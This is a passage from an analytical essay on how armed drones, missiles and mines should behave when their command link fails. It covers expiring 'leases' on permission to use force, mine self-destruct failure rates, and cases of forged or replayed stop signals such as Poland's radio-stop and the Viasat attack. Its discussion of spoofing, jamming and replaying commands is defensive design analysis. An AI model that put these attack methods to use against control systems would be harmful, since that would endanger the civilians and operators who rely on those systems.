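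The recovery took about 30 minutes, and IEEE Spectrum reported that fighters nearly took off to intercept the helicopter. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* cites a Navy spokesman who put it about 40 miles from Washington. At the average speed those figures imply, it was less than an hour from the city. The second ground station solved the problem after the lost-link program failed to, so an army should keep a second station ready even when it trusts the program.

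Armed drones have failed in the same way. In April 2009 a Predator carrying a Hellfire missile lost contact while supporting the war in Afghanistan, did not return to base and crashed, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release MQ-1 accident report* (2009). Another Predator disappeared in September 2017 after its satellite link failed, and investigators could not determine the cause, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lost Satellite Link Leads to Predator Disappearance in CENTCOM*. Accident reports cannot show how often the default works, because they leave out drones that lose their link and return safely.

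On September 13, 2009, the crew of an armed MQ-9 Reaper drone lost control of it over northern Afghanistan, and it headed for Tajikistan. After repeated attempts to regain control failed, the Air Force sent an F-15E from Bagram. The fighter hit the Reaper with a missile before the drone crossed the border, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. By some accounts, the missile wrecked only the engine, and the crew regained contact in time to steer the drone into a mountain.

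The U.S. Air Force's official statement, *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, reported no civilian injuries or property damage. A spokesman told Harwood that the service did not yet know how its operators had lost control (*USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan*). Shooting down the drone worked as a stop order of last resort because there was only one drone, it was over remote country and a fighter could reach it. None of these conditions would hold for 200 small drones heading for a border at once.

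### The drone that came down in Iran

In December 2011 Iran announced that it had captured an RQ-170, a secret American stealth drone, and showed it on television, apparently in good condition. The drone had come down in northeastern Iran, well over 200 km from the Afghan border, and the two governments still disagree about how that happened.

An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that Iran had jammed an American drone's control link, which put the drone on autopilot, and had then sent it false satellite-navigation signals. He said the drone landed in Iran because its computer calculated that it was at its home base in Afghanistan. With this method, the Iranians would not have needed to break into the control link. American officials blamed a malfunction and said they had no sign that hostile action brought the drone down.

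The spoofing claim is possible but unproven. Military receivers can use encrypted satellite signals that are very hard to forge, and a drone of this kind would probably also have had sensors that track its own motion. But an enemy can jam the encrypted signals, and a receiver that then falls back on the open civilian signal is much easier to deceive. In June 2012 a team led by Todd Humphreys at the University of Texas forged civilian signals and made a small helicopter drone descend in a test in New Mexico. The test showed that the method works on a civilian receiver, but it did not show that Iran used it on a stealth drone.

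Whichever account is right, the drone reached the ground intact enough to study, so any self-destruct mechanism it carried did not work. The case is the best argument for destroying a machine when its link fails over enemy territory. But if losing the link were enough to trigger self-destruction, an enemy with a strong jammer could destroy every drone in range, and some would fall on people. A safer design would require several conditions at once, such as a long loss of contact, a position well inside enemy territory and too little fuel to get home.

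### Flying on to the target

Some weapons continue an attack unless a sensor check fails. Storm Shadow, a British and French cruise missile, carries a heat-sensing camera that compares the target area with a stored picture. If the missile cannot confirm its target and the risk to civilians is high, it can fly to a crash point that planners picked before launch. It can therefore abandon an attack even though it has no recall link, which fits the requirement in Directive 3000.09 that a weapon end an attack it cannot complete as intended.

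The missile then endangers anyone at the crash point. Planners can sensibly choose a reservoir or an empty field, but they choose it hours ahead, and refugees could be camping in the field by the time the missile arrives. An enemy could also use smoke or fresh camouflage to make a real target fail the comparison, so that the safeguard wrongly stops the attack.

Ukraine used a fail-deadly default when it attacked Russian air bases on June 1, 2025, with 117 small drones launched from trucks hidden deep inside Russia. Its security service said that some of the drones switched to AI when they lost their signal, followed a planned route and detonated at their targets. This is the attacker's own account, and the service did not say how many drones did this. Bombers parked on a military airfield are about the most favorable targets for letting a drone continue its attack after losing its link, because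 they do not move and few civilians are likely to be near them.

Letting a machine continue freely after it loses the link is much riskier. Israel's Harpy, a one-way attack drone on sale since the 1990s, circles over an area and dives on any radar it detects, without human approval. Losing contact does not change how such a weapon behaves. Its safety depends on what it homes in on and how long it can stay airborne, because the Harpy's sensor cannot identify which army switched on a radar, or why.

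### Why jamming pushes armies toward autonomy

If a drone stops when its link fails, a jammer can defeat it. Anduril says heavy electronic warfare in Ukraine cut the effective hit rate of many drones to 10–15 percent, and that the company redesigned its own drones in response. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that navigation software that does not need a constant link could raise the hit rate from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. On those figures, an army would need about eight drones for each hit without the software and fewer than two with it.

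These are estimates, not results from controlled trials, but even a much smaller gain would persuade most commanders. The gain comes mainly from the machine finishing its flight toward a target that a person has already designated, as the Ukrainian drone's computer does for the last 500 meters, so the machine doesn't need to choose what to attack.

Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine can increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control. This is a single sentence in a newsletter and includes no figures, so it is better evidence of the trend than of its scale. The newsletter also reports that British officials are considering ending the rule that humans always choose targets, and that one argued adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop".

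Jamming protects the target if the drone breaks off when it loses its link. If the drone continues, jamming may protect nothing, and it also blocks the operator who might have called off the attack on seeing a bus arrive. Defenders will keep jamming because they can rarely tell which kind of drone is coming, and because jamming still works on the many drones that a pilot steers all the way. In some cases this will cut off the last person able to prevent a mistake.

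An alternative to autonomous targeting is to control the drone through a thin optical fiber that it trails behind it, which radio jammers cannot affect. Both armies in Ukraine fly such drones. The pilot can call off the attack at any point before the drone hits, unless the fiber snaps or runs out. The fiber is commonly 10 to 20 km long. These drones would not have suited the attack on the Russian air bases, but they work for much of the fighting near the front.

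Autonomy can also make a fail-safe default more reliable. In October 2026 the US Navy said it had flown an uncrewed aircraft on missions and landed it on ships without GPS or a pilot's control, according to Seapower Magazine's *Navy Flies Drones Without GPS, Lands Autonomously on Moving Ships* (2026). The Navy presented this as an advantage where an enemy jams satellites and communications. A drone that can find a moving ship by camera can also fly home when its link fails, without relying on satellite signals of the kind Iran claims to have forged. An army can buy such software for navigation without letting it pick targets.

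### Instructions given to people in advance

Human forces also lose contact, and governments have long given them orders for when they do. Each new British prime minister writes identical letters by hand to the commanders of the country's four nuclear missile submarines. A commander may open the letter only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the government and left no authorized successor. The reported options include retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the decision to the commander and placing the submarine under an ally's command. Officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office.

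The submarine's crew also listens for a regular signal from home, and the historian Peter Hennessy says its checks include whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. The crew can take its time because a hidden submarine loses little by waiting another day. A drone with 20 minutes of battery cannot wait that long, and it cannot judge what a silent radio station probably means.

Secrecy also works better for the letters than for drones. A letter that forbids retaliation deters an enemy as well as one that orders it, provided nobody knows which was written. An army that puts the same default in 5,000 drones will have trouble keeping it secret, because the enemy can read it from the first drone it recovers intact or work it out by jamming a few and watching what they do.

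In 2026 Iran gave an example of instructions prepared for a broken chain of command. On March 1, during the war with the United States and Israel, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi faced questions about attacks on Gulf states, including Oman. According to Arab Times' *Iran’s military units are acting independently* (2026), he told Al Jazeera that Iran's military units were "independent and somehow isolated" and were acting on general instructions given in advance. He said the attack on Oman, which had mediated between Tehran and Washington, "was not our choice".

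His explanation fits Iran's doctrine of "mosaic defense", which Gulf News describes as spreading command and weapons across many units so that the loss of one center or leader does not end the fighting. Araghchi wrote that the doctrine lets Iran decide "when — and how — the war will end", according to Business Today (2026). But if his account of Oman is true, the government had already lost some control over the course of the war, because units that can keep fighting without the capital can also do so against its wishes.

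There are reasons to doubt him. Arab Times points out that the remark could be an excuse and a way to calm angry neighbors. Araghchi also said that the government had told its armed forces to choose their targets carefully, which suggests that at least some orders were getting through. Although the units had prepared for isolation, the Institute for the Study of War (2026) judged that the killing of senior leaders had probably weakened Iranian forces' ability to coordinate and respond.

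A government with automated weapons could offer the same excuse, but it would be weaker. Someone on its staff chose before launch what the weapons would do if the link was lost, and the code would probably show that choice. A local commander with "general instructions" can decide to spare a mediator's port, but a program set to attack any fuel depot in an area would spare the port only if an engineer had marked it as forbidden.

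### Matching the default to the weapon, the moment and the place

The right default depends partly on the probability, *p*, that silence conceals a good reason to stop. Stopping is the better default if a wrongful attack does more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times as much harm as a wrongful stop. On a heavily jammed front, where commanders want to call off perhaps one attack in 100, a wrongful attack would have to be more than 99 times as harmful for stopping to be better. In the first hour of a truce, *p* might be 90 percent, so stopping is better unless a wrongful stop is more than nine times as harmful as a wrongful attack.

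One setting for a whole force will therefore be wrong much of the time. An army might choose something like this:

| Machine and situation | Default when the link fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance drone over its own territory | Circle briefly, then return | Contact may come back, and little depends on the mission |
| Attack drone before its turn-back point | Turn back, or go to a crash point it rechecks by camera | Nobody can confirm the target again |
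| Attack drone in its last 500 meters | Continue to the approved target if the camera still confirms it | Breaking off late over a city may be as dangerous |
| Any armed aircraft near a neutral border | Turn away, and come down short of the border if it cannot | Crossing could bring another country into the war |
| Drone boat in a shipping lane | Idle with lights and a beacon on | Other vessels need to see it |
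| Air-defense gun during a raid | Fire only at munitions heading for the place it protects | Silence may be part of the attack |
| Attack drone flying as a truce begins | Turn back | Silence probably conceals an order to stop |

The case in the last row is the hardest to program. A drone that has lost contact cannot receive notice that a truce has begun, so commanders who know that talks are close have to change the default before takeoff or set it to change automatically after a certain time.

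Varied defaults also need more testing. Three types of machine, four phases of flight and three kinds of place make 36 combinations. If an army tested each one as strictly as a stop order, with 59 flights and no failures, it would need 2,124 flights. Simulation could replace some of these flights, but the Fire Scout's return program failed on a real flight, so the army would still have to cut the link on real aircraft.

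A default that varies by location works only if the machine knows where it is. A drone with a false position might idle without lights in a shipping lane, or continue an attack on the wrong side of a border. When a drone's position sources disagree, its software should treat the position as unknown and rule out any new attack, even if its stored map would allow one.

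## Authorization that expires unless renewed

A machine whose default is to continue its mission may keep attacking until it runs out of fuel or ammunition. Its commanders can set an earlier limit by making its permission to use force expire unless they renew it. Jamming, a dead transmitter or a broken receiver then cannot prolong the attack.

The faults that block a stop order can also block renewals, which stops a force that its commanders want to keep fighting. A longer permission reduces this risk, but it also lets the force fight on for longer when a stop order is lost.

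### Leases on computer files

Computer scientists call this kind of permission a lease. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) describes it as a contract that gives "specified rights over property for a limited period of time". The paper addresses a problem with office computers, which keep copies of files from a central server to avoid fetching them repeatedly. If someone changes a file on the server, other computers may go on using their old copies.

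If a lease lasts ten seconds, a computer can use its copy of the file for that long, and the server will not change the file during that time without the computer's approval. If the computer has crashed or someone has cut its cable, the server waits for the lease to expire and then makes the change. It doesn't need to contact the computer, because once the lease has expired, the computer has to check with the server before using its copy.

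Headquarters can use the same method to avoid part of the two generals problem. If every machine's permission expires at noon and the clocks and cut-offs work, headquarters knows soon afterwards that all have stopped, even if none has replied. Gray and Cheriton called this the ability to "draw conclusions after a passage of time, possibly in the absence of communication".

On an armed machine, a lease would work in four steps:

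1. Headquarters issues an authenticated permission that names the machine, the area and the time when the permission ends.
2. Headquarters sends renewals well before that time and keeps trying, in case some do not arrive.
3. If no renewal arrives, the machine's own timer runs out and a circuit outside its main computer disables the weapon.
4. The machine goes into its safe state, which might mean flying home or idling, depending on where it is.

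Gray and Cheriton proposed that a server broadcast a single renewal covering all the files that many computers share. To change a file, the server leaves it out of the next broadcast and waits for the existing leases on it to expire. A headquarters could likewise broadcast a list of the districts where its machines may attack. If it dropped a district from the list, the machines there would stop attacking when their leases ran out, and headquarters would not have to collect an acknowledgment from each one.

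### How long a cut-off machine can go on

A machine that loses contact can keep attacking for at most the time left on its lease, plus any error in its clock and the time it needs to finish an attack already under way. Suppose a drone loses contact just after receiving a 120-second lease, its clock could be two seconds slow, and its final approach takes 18 seconds. It will stop within 140 seconds, during which it could fly almost 4 km at 100 km/h.

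The machine has to count from when headquarters sent the lease. If it counts from when the lease arrived, a delayed message extends the permission. Gray and Cheriton's formula for the usable term, *t*<sub>c</sub>, corrects for this:

*t*<sub>c</sub> = max(0, *t*<sub>s</sub> − *d* − *ε*)

Here *t*<sub>s</sub> is the term the server issued, *d* is the time the message took to arrive and be processed, and *ε* is an allowance for clock error. If a 120-second lease takes one second to arrive and the allowance is two seconds, the machine should stop after 117 seconds. Subtracting the allowance prevents a small clock error from letting the machine run past its deadline.

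In the earlier example of a thousand machines, ten never received the stop order and made 300 more attacks in five hours. With a two-minute lease, they would have made about two. Headquarters should still send a stop order, because it can end an attack sooner than the lease does. If 1 percent of the machines miss the order and, independently, 1 percent have a faulty timer, one machine in 10,000 keeps attacking.

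### Choosing the length of the lease

Suppose headquarters tries to renew a 120-second lease every ten seconds. Twelve losses in a row then cause a false stop. If half the messages are lost at random, the chance that twelve given attempts all fail is 0.5¹², or about 0.02 percent. If 90 percent are lost, it is 0.9¹², or about 28 percent. In continuous operation, a false stop would occur about once every 23 hours at 50 percent loss and about once every four minutes at 90 percent.

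These figures assume that message losses are independent. Jamming makes losses cluster, because a jammer that blocks one message will probably still be on ten seconds later. Suppose a jammer is on for 15 minutes and then off for 15. It blocks half the messages on average, so the formula still gives 0.02 percent. But the lease lapses two minutes into every period of jamming, leaving the machine without permission for 13 minutes in every 30, or 43 percent of the time.

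A jammer that covers 200 drones can also make all their authorizations lapse together. If the drones lost messages independently at the 50 percent rate, it would be unusual for even one authorization to lapse in a given two-minute period.

The table compares four lease lengths, with a renewal attempt every ten seconds. The last column applies to the ten machines that never receive a stop order.

| Lease | False stop per window, 50% lost at random | False stop per window, 90% lost at random | Time without permission in a 15-minute jam | Attacks by the ten machines before expiry |
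|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 12.5% | 73% | 14.5 minutes | Fewer than 1 |
| 2 minutes | 0.02% | 28% | 13 minutes | 2 |
| 10 minutes | Almost zero | 0.2% | 5 minutes | 10 |
| 24 hours | Almost zero | Almost zero | None | 1,440 |

A 24-hour lease almost eliminates false stops from jamming, since an enemy would have to block every renewal for a whole day. But a machine that loses contact just after a renewal can keep attacking for a day, perhaps well into a ceasefire. The lease would not restrain a small drone, because the drone's battery would run out first. A lease that long makes more sense for a sentry gun or a boat that stays in place for weeks.

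Short leases worked well for computer files. Gray and Cheriton calculated that a ten-second lease would cut the traffic needed to keep copies up to date by 90 percent, compared with checking every time a copy was used. A longer lease would have saved little more. That result depends on an office network where most messages arrive, so it does not justify ten-second leases on drones near a front where communications are jammed.

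### Land mines that switch themselves off

Armies have long used land mines that destroy or disable themselves after a set time, a form of expiring authorization that nobody can renew. The main treaty rules are in the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II. It is part of the convention under which states are now discussing autonomous weapons. It took effect in December 1998 and has 106 parties, according to the United Nations.

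The protocol requires anti-personnel mines delivered from a distance by artillery, missiles or aircraft to have two mechanisms. The first must destroy at least 90 percent of activated mines within 30 days. The second, called self-deactivation, makes a mine inoperable when an essential part, such as a battery, runs out permanently. Together they must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 activated mines still works as a mine after 120 days. If 10 percent survive the first mechanism and the two fail independently, the second must fail no more than 1 percent of the time.

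Hand-laid anti-personnel mines must meet the same standard unless they are inside a marked, guarded area that keeps civilians out. Anti-vehicle mines delivered from a distance need such mechanisms only "to the extent feasible". States could delay compliance for older anti-personnel mines by up to nine years. The limits are standards for design and construction, so a mine that meets them on paper may perform worse in a desert.

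The best public evidence on how self-destructing mines perform in the field comes from the 1991 Gulf War, as described in *Military Operations*, a 2002 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. American forces reported using 117,634 of these mines, with timers set for 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. The Pentagon's mine program office said that tests of almost 67,000 mines had left none live, and claimed that only one in 10,000 would fail to self-destruct. At that rate, about 12 of the mines used in the war should have failed, but a contractor that cleared one of seven sectors of the Kuwaiti battlefield reported finding 1,977 that had.

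The Department of Defense called the contractor's data unreliable because the contractor had counted 746 duds of one artillery-delivered mine, the RAAM, although American forces had fired only 432. GAO could not resolve this serious discrepancy. But the official who managed the Pentagon's mine program had visited the clearance operation and judged the contractor's records accurate, and the department offered no alternative count.

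Even without the artillery-delivered mines, the contractor's count, which covers only one sector, includes 1,046 air-dropped Gator mines. That is 0.9 percent of all the Gators US forces reported using, about 90 times the claimed failure rate of one in 10,000. Some of those could be misidentified too, but other evidence also points to a failure rate well above the claimed one. According to an Army manual quoted by GAO, 2 to 5 percent of these mines fail to self-destruct as intended. A later Army study put the dud rate for RAAM mines above 7 percent with short timers and above 10 percent with long ones.

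A dud is not always dangerous. In a test of another system, Volcano, 66 of 564 mines failed, but GAO describes only one of the failures as a hazardous dud, and 24 of the mines had never armed. Self-deactivation should also have left many of the duds in Kuwait unable to work as mines. But members of the clearance teams thought some Gators had exploded on their own more than a year after the war, perhaps because of the heat.

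An army planning to put timers on 10,000 machines should not rely on the failure rate measured at a proving ground. At that rate, one in 10,000, it would expect one machine to keep its permission after the deadline, compared with 200 at the 2 percent rate in the Army manual. Timers on machines that return to base should fail less often than those on mines, because technicians can test them between missions.

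Mines also show how a badly chosen safe state can be dangerous. In March 2026, images from a village near Shiraz, Iran, appeared to show American Gator anti-tank mines, and Iranian state television said the devices had killed several people. CBS News reported in *U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines in Iranian village near Shiraz* that it could not verify the images, and US Central Command declined to comment. A Human Rights Watch adviser told CBS that the self-destruct setting could make such a mine explode hours or days after landing, beside someone unaware of it. When the lease on a drone or gun runs out, locking the weapon is usually much safer than blowing it up.

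Many governments do not accept a timer as a sufficient safeguard. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits anti-personnel mines with or without one, and it binds 162 countries, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the treaty in 2025 and 2026. A state that leaves must still meet the limits on timers in Amended Protocol II if it belongs to that protocol.

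### Slow clocks and false clocks

A lease depends on two clocks, one on the machine and one at headquarters. If the machine's clock runs slow, the machine keeps attacking after headquarters thinks its permission has ended. If the headquarters clock runs fast, headquarters announces a stop before the machine has stopped. The opposite errors are safer for the people under attack but can make the machine stop before headquarters intends.

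Ordinary clock drift is a small problem. A typical quartz clock gains or loses about two seconds a day, which is a few thousandths of a second over a two-minute lease. Self-destructing mines allow for much larger timing errors because they begin to self-destruct before the set time is up. According to the manual that GAO quotes, they do so at between 80 and 100 percent of the set time, so a four-hour mine may self-destruct after 3 hours and 12 minutes.

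Deliberate tampering is harder to guard against. Gray and Cheriton excluded clock failures from their guarantee because these were much rarer than crashes in the systems they considered, but in war someone may cause them on purpose. If a drone sets its clock by satellite, false signals can turn the clock back an hour, giving the drone an extra hour to attack, or turn it forward and end the lease at once.

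An enemy under attack would normally want to move the machine's clock forward so that the authorization expires early. The machine's own crew may have the most reason to slow the clock, if false stops keep interrupting their missions. An enemy might also slow it after a truce, so that the other side's machines keep fighting and break the agreement.

The simplest protection is to time the lease with a counter that only counts up and that neither satellite signals nor the main computer can reset. The machine should treat its lease as expired whenever it restarts, because otherwise switching it off and on could restore permission that had run out. A second counter that could also end the lease would make the machine less likely to keep operating when it should stop, but more likely to stop by mistake, as a second termination circuit does on a rocket.

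As a cruder backup, engineers could copy self-deactivating mines and power the firing circuit from a small sealed battery that lasts for one mission. The weapon would then eventually be unable to fire, whatever the clock reads. A sentry gun wired to the electricity grid would need this backup most. A battery is a very inaccurate timer, though, so it could limit an attack to a day or so but not to two minutes.

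### Who may renew, and for how long

If any one of three officials can renew a lease, the force stops only when all three decline to renew, just as if all three had to agree to a stop. If each official has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly renewing, the force fails to stop when it should 27 percent of the time. Requiring two approvals for each renewal reduces this to 2.8 percent.

Requiring two of three officials to renew the authorization can stop a force that should continue. If each official is independently unavailable 10 percent of the time and they have one chance a day to renew, the chance of at least one false stop in a month is about 57 percent. To reduce that risk, they would need several hours to complete each renewal, and deputies who can take their place.

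People cannot approve a renewal every ten seconds, so a computer would have to renew short leases. But it could keep renewing them after everyone at the control station was dead. An army could therefore let a machine attack only while two leases were valid: a two-minute lease that the control station renews automatically and a 24-hour lease that needs a person's approval. On a heavily jammed front, commanders might drop the short lease and keep the long one, so an unsupervised machine would still lose its authority to attack within 24 hours of the last approval.

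Once someone has ordered a stop, headquarters has to block all further renewals, or an automatic program could keep renewing the force's authorization. Similarly, in Gray and Cheriton's lease system, the server grants no new leases on a file while a change to it is waiting.

They also considered a server that crashes and loses its record of the leases it has issued. After restarting, the server waits for the longest term it could have granted before changing anything. If an attack destroyed a headquarters and its records, its successor likewise could not assume that the machines had stopped until the longest permitted lease had run out.

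Commanders who lose machines to false stops will want longer leases. The Andrew file system, which Gray and Cheriton discuss, originally made computers check a file every time they opened it. This overloaded the servers, so the designers switched to permission that effectively never expired. After a communications failure, a computer could then use an outdated file until the next check, which ran every ten minutes. An army could similarly lengthen its leases to a month, and the timer would then give little protection. To prevent this, engineers could build a maximum term into the timer and make it reject renewals dated for the future, so that a crew could not load 30 one-day leases at once.

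### When permission runs out during a fight

A drone's authorization could expire when it is five seconds from its target. Letting it finish would extend the attack a few seconds past the deadline, and breaking off that late could be more dangerous. A stricter rule would stop the drone from starting an attack it could not finish in time, so with 60 seconds left it would not begin a 90-second approach. This would keep attacks from running past the deadline to finish, but the drone could not start some attacks near the end of each authorization period.

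Troops who rely on an armed robot need warning before its authorization expires. If the robot is covering a retreat, a light or radio tone could signal to the soldiers beside it that one minute remains. One of them might also be allowed to press a button on the robot that extends the authorization by five minutes, which would work even under jamming. The robot should accept only one or two such extensions, because an enemy who captured it could press the same button.

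An air-defense gun whose authorization had expired could still fire on incoming munitions under the narrow self-defense exemption, so that the expiry would not leave a city undefended.

If machines renew their authorization from the same broadcast, jamming it makes all their authorizations expire together, which could leave a unit without any cover. Commanders could stagger the authorizations so that some last two minutes and others up to twelve. Troops would then see the first machines stop and have time to react, but the last machines could keep attacking for ten minutes after the first have stopped.

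## Forged stop orders and jamming by an enemy

An enemy can stop a whole force by jamming the broadcast that renews its authorization. If the enemy can also imitate the force's commanders or record and replay their messages, he can choose when the force stops, or keep it fighting after its commanders have told it to stop.

### Forging, replaying and blocking

To forge a stop order, an attacker composes a new message and gets the receiver to accept it as genuine. The British did this to German pilots in October 1943, during a bombing raid on Kassel. German speakers in England imitated the night fighters' ground controllers over the radio and countermanded the real controllers' orders. The Luftwaffe reportedly switched to women controllers so that pilots could tell which voices were real, and the British responded by using German-speaking women too.

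Replaying a stop order takes less skill than forging one. The attacker records a genuine message and transmits it again later. Encryption alone does not prevent this, because he doesn't need to read or change the message. He only has to notice that the machines halted when headquarters sent it.

Blocking means jamming a genuine stop order so that it never arrives. A militia that opposes a truce may block an order to its enemy's force in the hope that one more attack will wreck the truce, and a government may do so because it wants the other side to take the blame for breaking it.

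| Attack | What the attacker gains | Default that makes it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Forging a stop | A false stop at a moment he chooses | Staying stopped until a commander lifts the order |
| Replaying an old stop | The same, without knowing any secret | Treating every past order as valid until someone cancels it |
| Replaying an old renewal or restart | A failed stop, such as an attack after a truce | Resuming as soon as permission arrives |
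| Blocking a real stop | A failed stop | Continuing when the link fails |
| Blocking renewals or heartbeats | A false stop | Stopping when the link fails |

An attacker can also combine forged orders with jamming. If a forged order makes a gun hold fire until its commander tells it to resume, the attacker can prolong the halt by jamming the commander's reply.

### The Polish radio-stop

Polish railways have an emergency signal called radio-stop that halts every train in range listening on the channel it is sent on. The older, analog version does not check who sent the signal.

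On the night of August 25, 2023, unauthorized signals delayed more than 20 trains in the northwestern Polish province of West Pomerania, according to Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023). That Sunday, five trains stopped for a few minutes near Białystok, on the other side of the country. Radio Kielce's *Policja zatrzymała dwóch mężczyzn* reported another stoppage around noon on a nearby line. Police arrested two Polish men, aged 24 and 29, and seized radio equipment. The older man was a police officer, and Polskie Radio's *Polish police fires officer suspected of unauthorised stopping of trains* (2023) reported his dismissal four days later.

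The disruption continued after the arrests. According to Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions*, signals had stopped 25 trains in four other regions by 1 p.m. on Tuesday, so other people were almost certainly transmitting too.

Some of the broadcasts reportedly included the Russian national anthem, but investigators had not settled on a motive when ASIS International's *Polish Pranksters or Russian Saboteurs* was published. Two accounts of the views of Stanisław Żaryn, a senior security official, are hard to reconcile. In The Record's *Two suspects arrested following Poland railway hack* (2023), he alleges sabotage in support of Russia. Cybersecurity Help's *Poland arrests two men in connection to railway hacking* quotes him as saying there were no grounds at that stage to suggest a foreign state had inspired the incident. An army whose machines were halted this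 way would also have trouble deciding whether it was under attack.

Ireneusz Merchel, the head of the company that runs the tracks, said in Radio Kraków's *PKP PLK* that forged stop signals were fairly common, delayed passenger trains by less than 20 minutes and never made the railway unsafe. Poland's Internal Security Agency (ABW) considered a later case more serious. According to ABW's *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku*, the agency needed several months to catch a 57-year-old man who had been stopping trains on bridges in Wrocław since March 2024, and said that he had risked a large-scale disaster. The two assessments may differ partly because of where the trains stopped, since passengers can wait more safely at a platform than on a bridge.

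Merchel kept the signal in service because it had prevented many dangerous incidents. He estimated that replacing the equipment would cost about 200 million złoty, roughly $50 million at the time, and that train companies would pay most of it. Ministerstwo Infrastruktury (2025), Poland's infrastructure ministry, reported more than a year later that the track company was still only planning to study a signal that would be harder to imitate. The company had begun to replace 500 old radio sets with ones that could use such a signal, but it could switch off the analog system only once a digital railway radio network, GSM-R, was running. GSM-R equipment was in place on about 1,600 km of track. A project to cover about 13,800 km was under way, but the ministry could not give a completion date.

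An army that fielded a weak stop signal would likewise have to keep transmitting it until every machine had been converted, or leave the unconverted machines with no way to receive a stop order.

The digital network is also vulnerable, because trains cannot run safely without it. On June 23, 2026, GSM-R failed across Germany and every train halted. Nearly two and a half hours after first reporting the fault, the national operator announced that service was resuming, according to Telegraph India's *Passengers stranded after communication system failure cripples Germany's rail network* (2026). SC Media's *Nationwide GSM-R outage halts German trains* (2026) found no evidence of a cyberattack. This single fault in a more modern system caused far more disruption than the Polish forgeries, which delayed dozens of trains by minutes. An enemy could not stop a whole country's trains by jamming from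 one place, but might do so by disabling the equipment at the network's core.

### A brake command that anyone nearby could send

A weak check on commands can let an attacker prevent a stop as well as force one. *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol*, a July 2025 warning from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, covers the radio link between a freight locomotive and a device on the train's last car that can apply the brakes. According to the warning, an attacker could send commands to the device and either stop the train suddenly or make its brakes fail.

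The link relies on a checksum, a number calculated from a message's contents that lets the receiver detect accidental errors. A checksum does not identify the sender, because anyone who knows the formula can calculate it. The flaw is in the shared protocol and affects every version. Siemens, one of the manufacturers, said that no software fix was planned, and the railroads' trade association is working on new equipment. According to the headline of SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio*, the industry had known about the problem for 20 years.

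CISA knew of no attack that had used the flaw, and an attacker would have to be near the train. Getting that close is much less of an obstacle in a war, where the enemy is often already within radio range.

### Genuine commands from an intruder

The intruder who attacked the satellite company Viasat did not need to forge commands. On February 24, 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, the intruder disabled modems on the company's KA-SAT network, which provides internet access across Europe. The intruder had entered through a badly configured gateway for remote staff and reached the part of the network that operators use to manage it. "Legitimate, targeted management commands" then went out from there to a large number of home modems at once, according to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview*. The commands overwrote data that the modems needed to connect.

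The attack hit most of the modems then active in Ukraine. BTW Media's *Viasat KA-SAT and the satellite outage that exposed wartime dependency* reports that it affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe, and that Britain, the European Union and the United States all blamed Russia. US and EU officials said the aim was to disrupt the Ukrainian government's and military's communications, according to The Record's *Viasat hack was two incidents and resulted in sanctions*. The attack did not affect government users whom Viasat served directly, and Data Center Dynamics' *Viasat* quotes the company as saying the modems were "not permanently unusable".

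Besides the intruder's commands, the attack included a flood of traffic from other modems in Ukraine that knocked some users offline, according to CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, an entry in a legal database run by a NATO-affiliated research center. An enemy could attack an automated force in the same way, by sending false stop orders while jamming the signals of operators trying to countermand them.

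Checking the sender would not have protected the modems, because the commands really did come from the management system. For an automated force, the equivalent target is the computer that issues stop orders. Its owners could keep the secret key on a device with no network connection and require a person to press a button on it for each order. This would delay a genuine halt by a few seconds, but an intruder could no longer issue a stop order remotely. They could also keep commands that erase a machine's memory off the stop channel, so that a false stop could be reversed.

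The attack also cut the remote link to 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. Their manufacturer, Enercon, said they kept generating power automatically. Continuing to operate without a link is a sensible default for a turbine, but it is much more dangerous for an armed drone.

### What each defense costs

Authentication, which the encrypted receivers on rocket ranges use, proves that a message came from someone who holds a secret key. The simplest method gives the same key to headquarters and every machine. But if 5,000 drones share one key, an enemy who extracts it from a single wreck can halt the other 4,999. Giving each drone its own key avoids this, but headquarters must then send 5,000 different orders. At ten orders a second, sending them all would take more than eight minutes.

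A digital signature solves both problems. Headquarters signs one order with a private key, and each drone holds a matching public key that can check the signature but cannot create one. The enemy therefore cannot use anything in a captured drone to forge an order. However, a signature makes the message longer, which gives a jammer more time to disrupt it. A common type of signature is 512 bits long and would take 3.2 seconds to send over a slow link of 160 bits per second, compared with 0.2 seconds for a 32-bit code.

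Stricter checks also reject some genuine orders. If a maintenance crew loads last month's keys into ten machines, those machines will reject a real stop order as a forgery and keep operating.

A signature doesn't prevent replay, because a recorded order carries a valid one. One remedy is to include a one-time code, which a machine accepts once and then deletes. This works well for machines that received the original order. But a drone that missed it because it was behind a hill would still accept the code, so an enemy who recorded the broadcast could use it to stop that drone weeks later.

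The same gap exists if orders are numbered and drones ignore any number that is not higher than the last one they accepted. A drone that accepted order 40 and missed order 41 will still obey a recording of 41 until it receives a later order.

A freshness check keeps an enemy from replaying old stop orders by making each order expire. If a machine rejects any stop order more than a minute old, the enemy can replay it only within that minute, when doing so would mostly help deliver an order headquarters had just sent. The check depends on the machine's clock, so a sentry gun whose quartz clock had not been synchronized for over a month could reject a genuine order as stale. An enemy could cause the same failure deliberately by forging satellite time signals.

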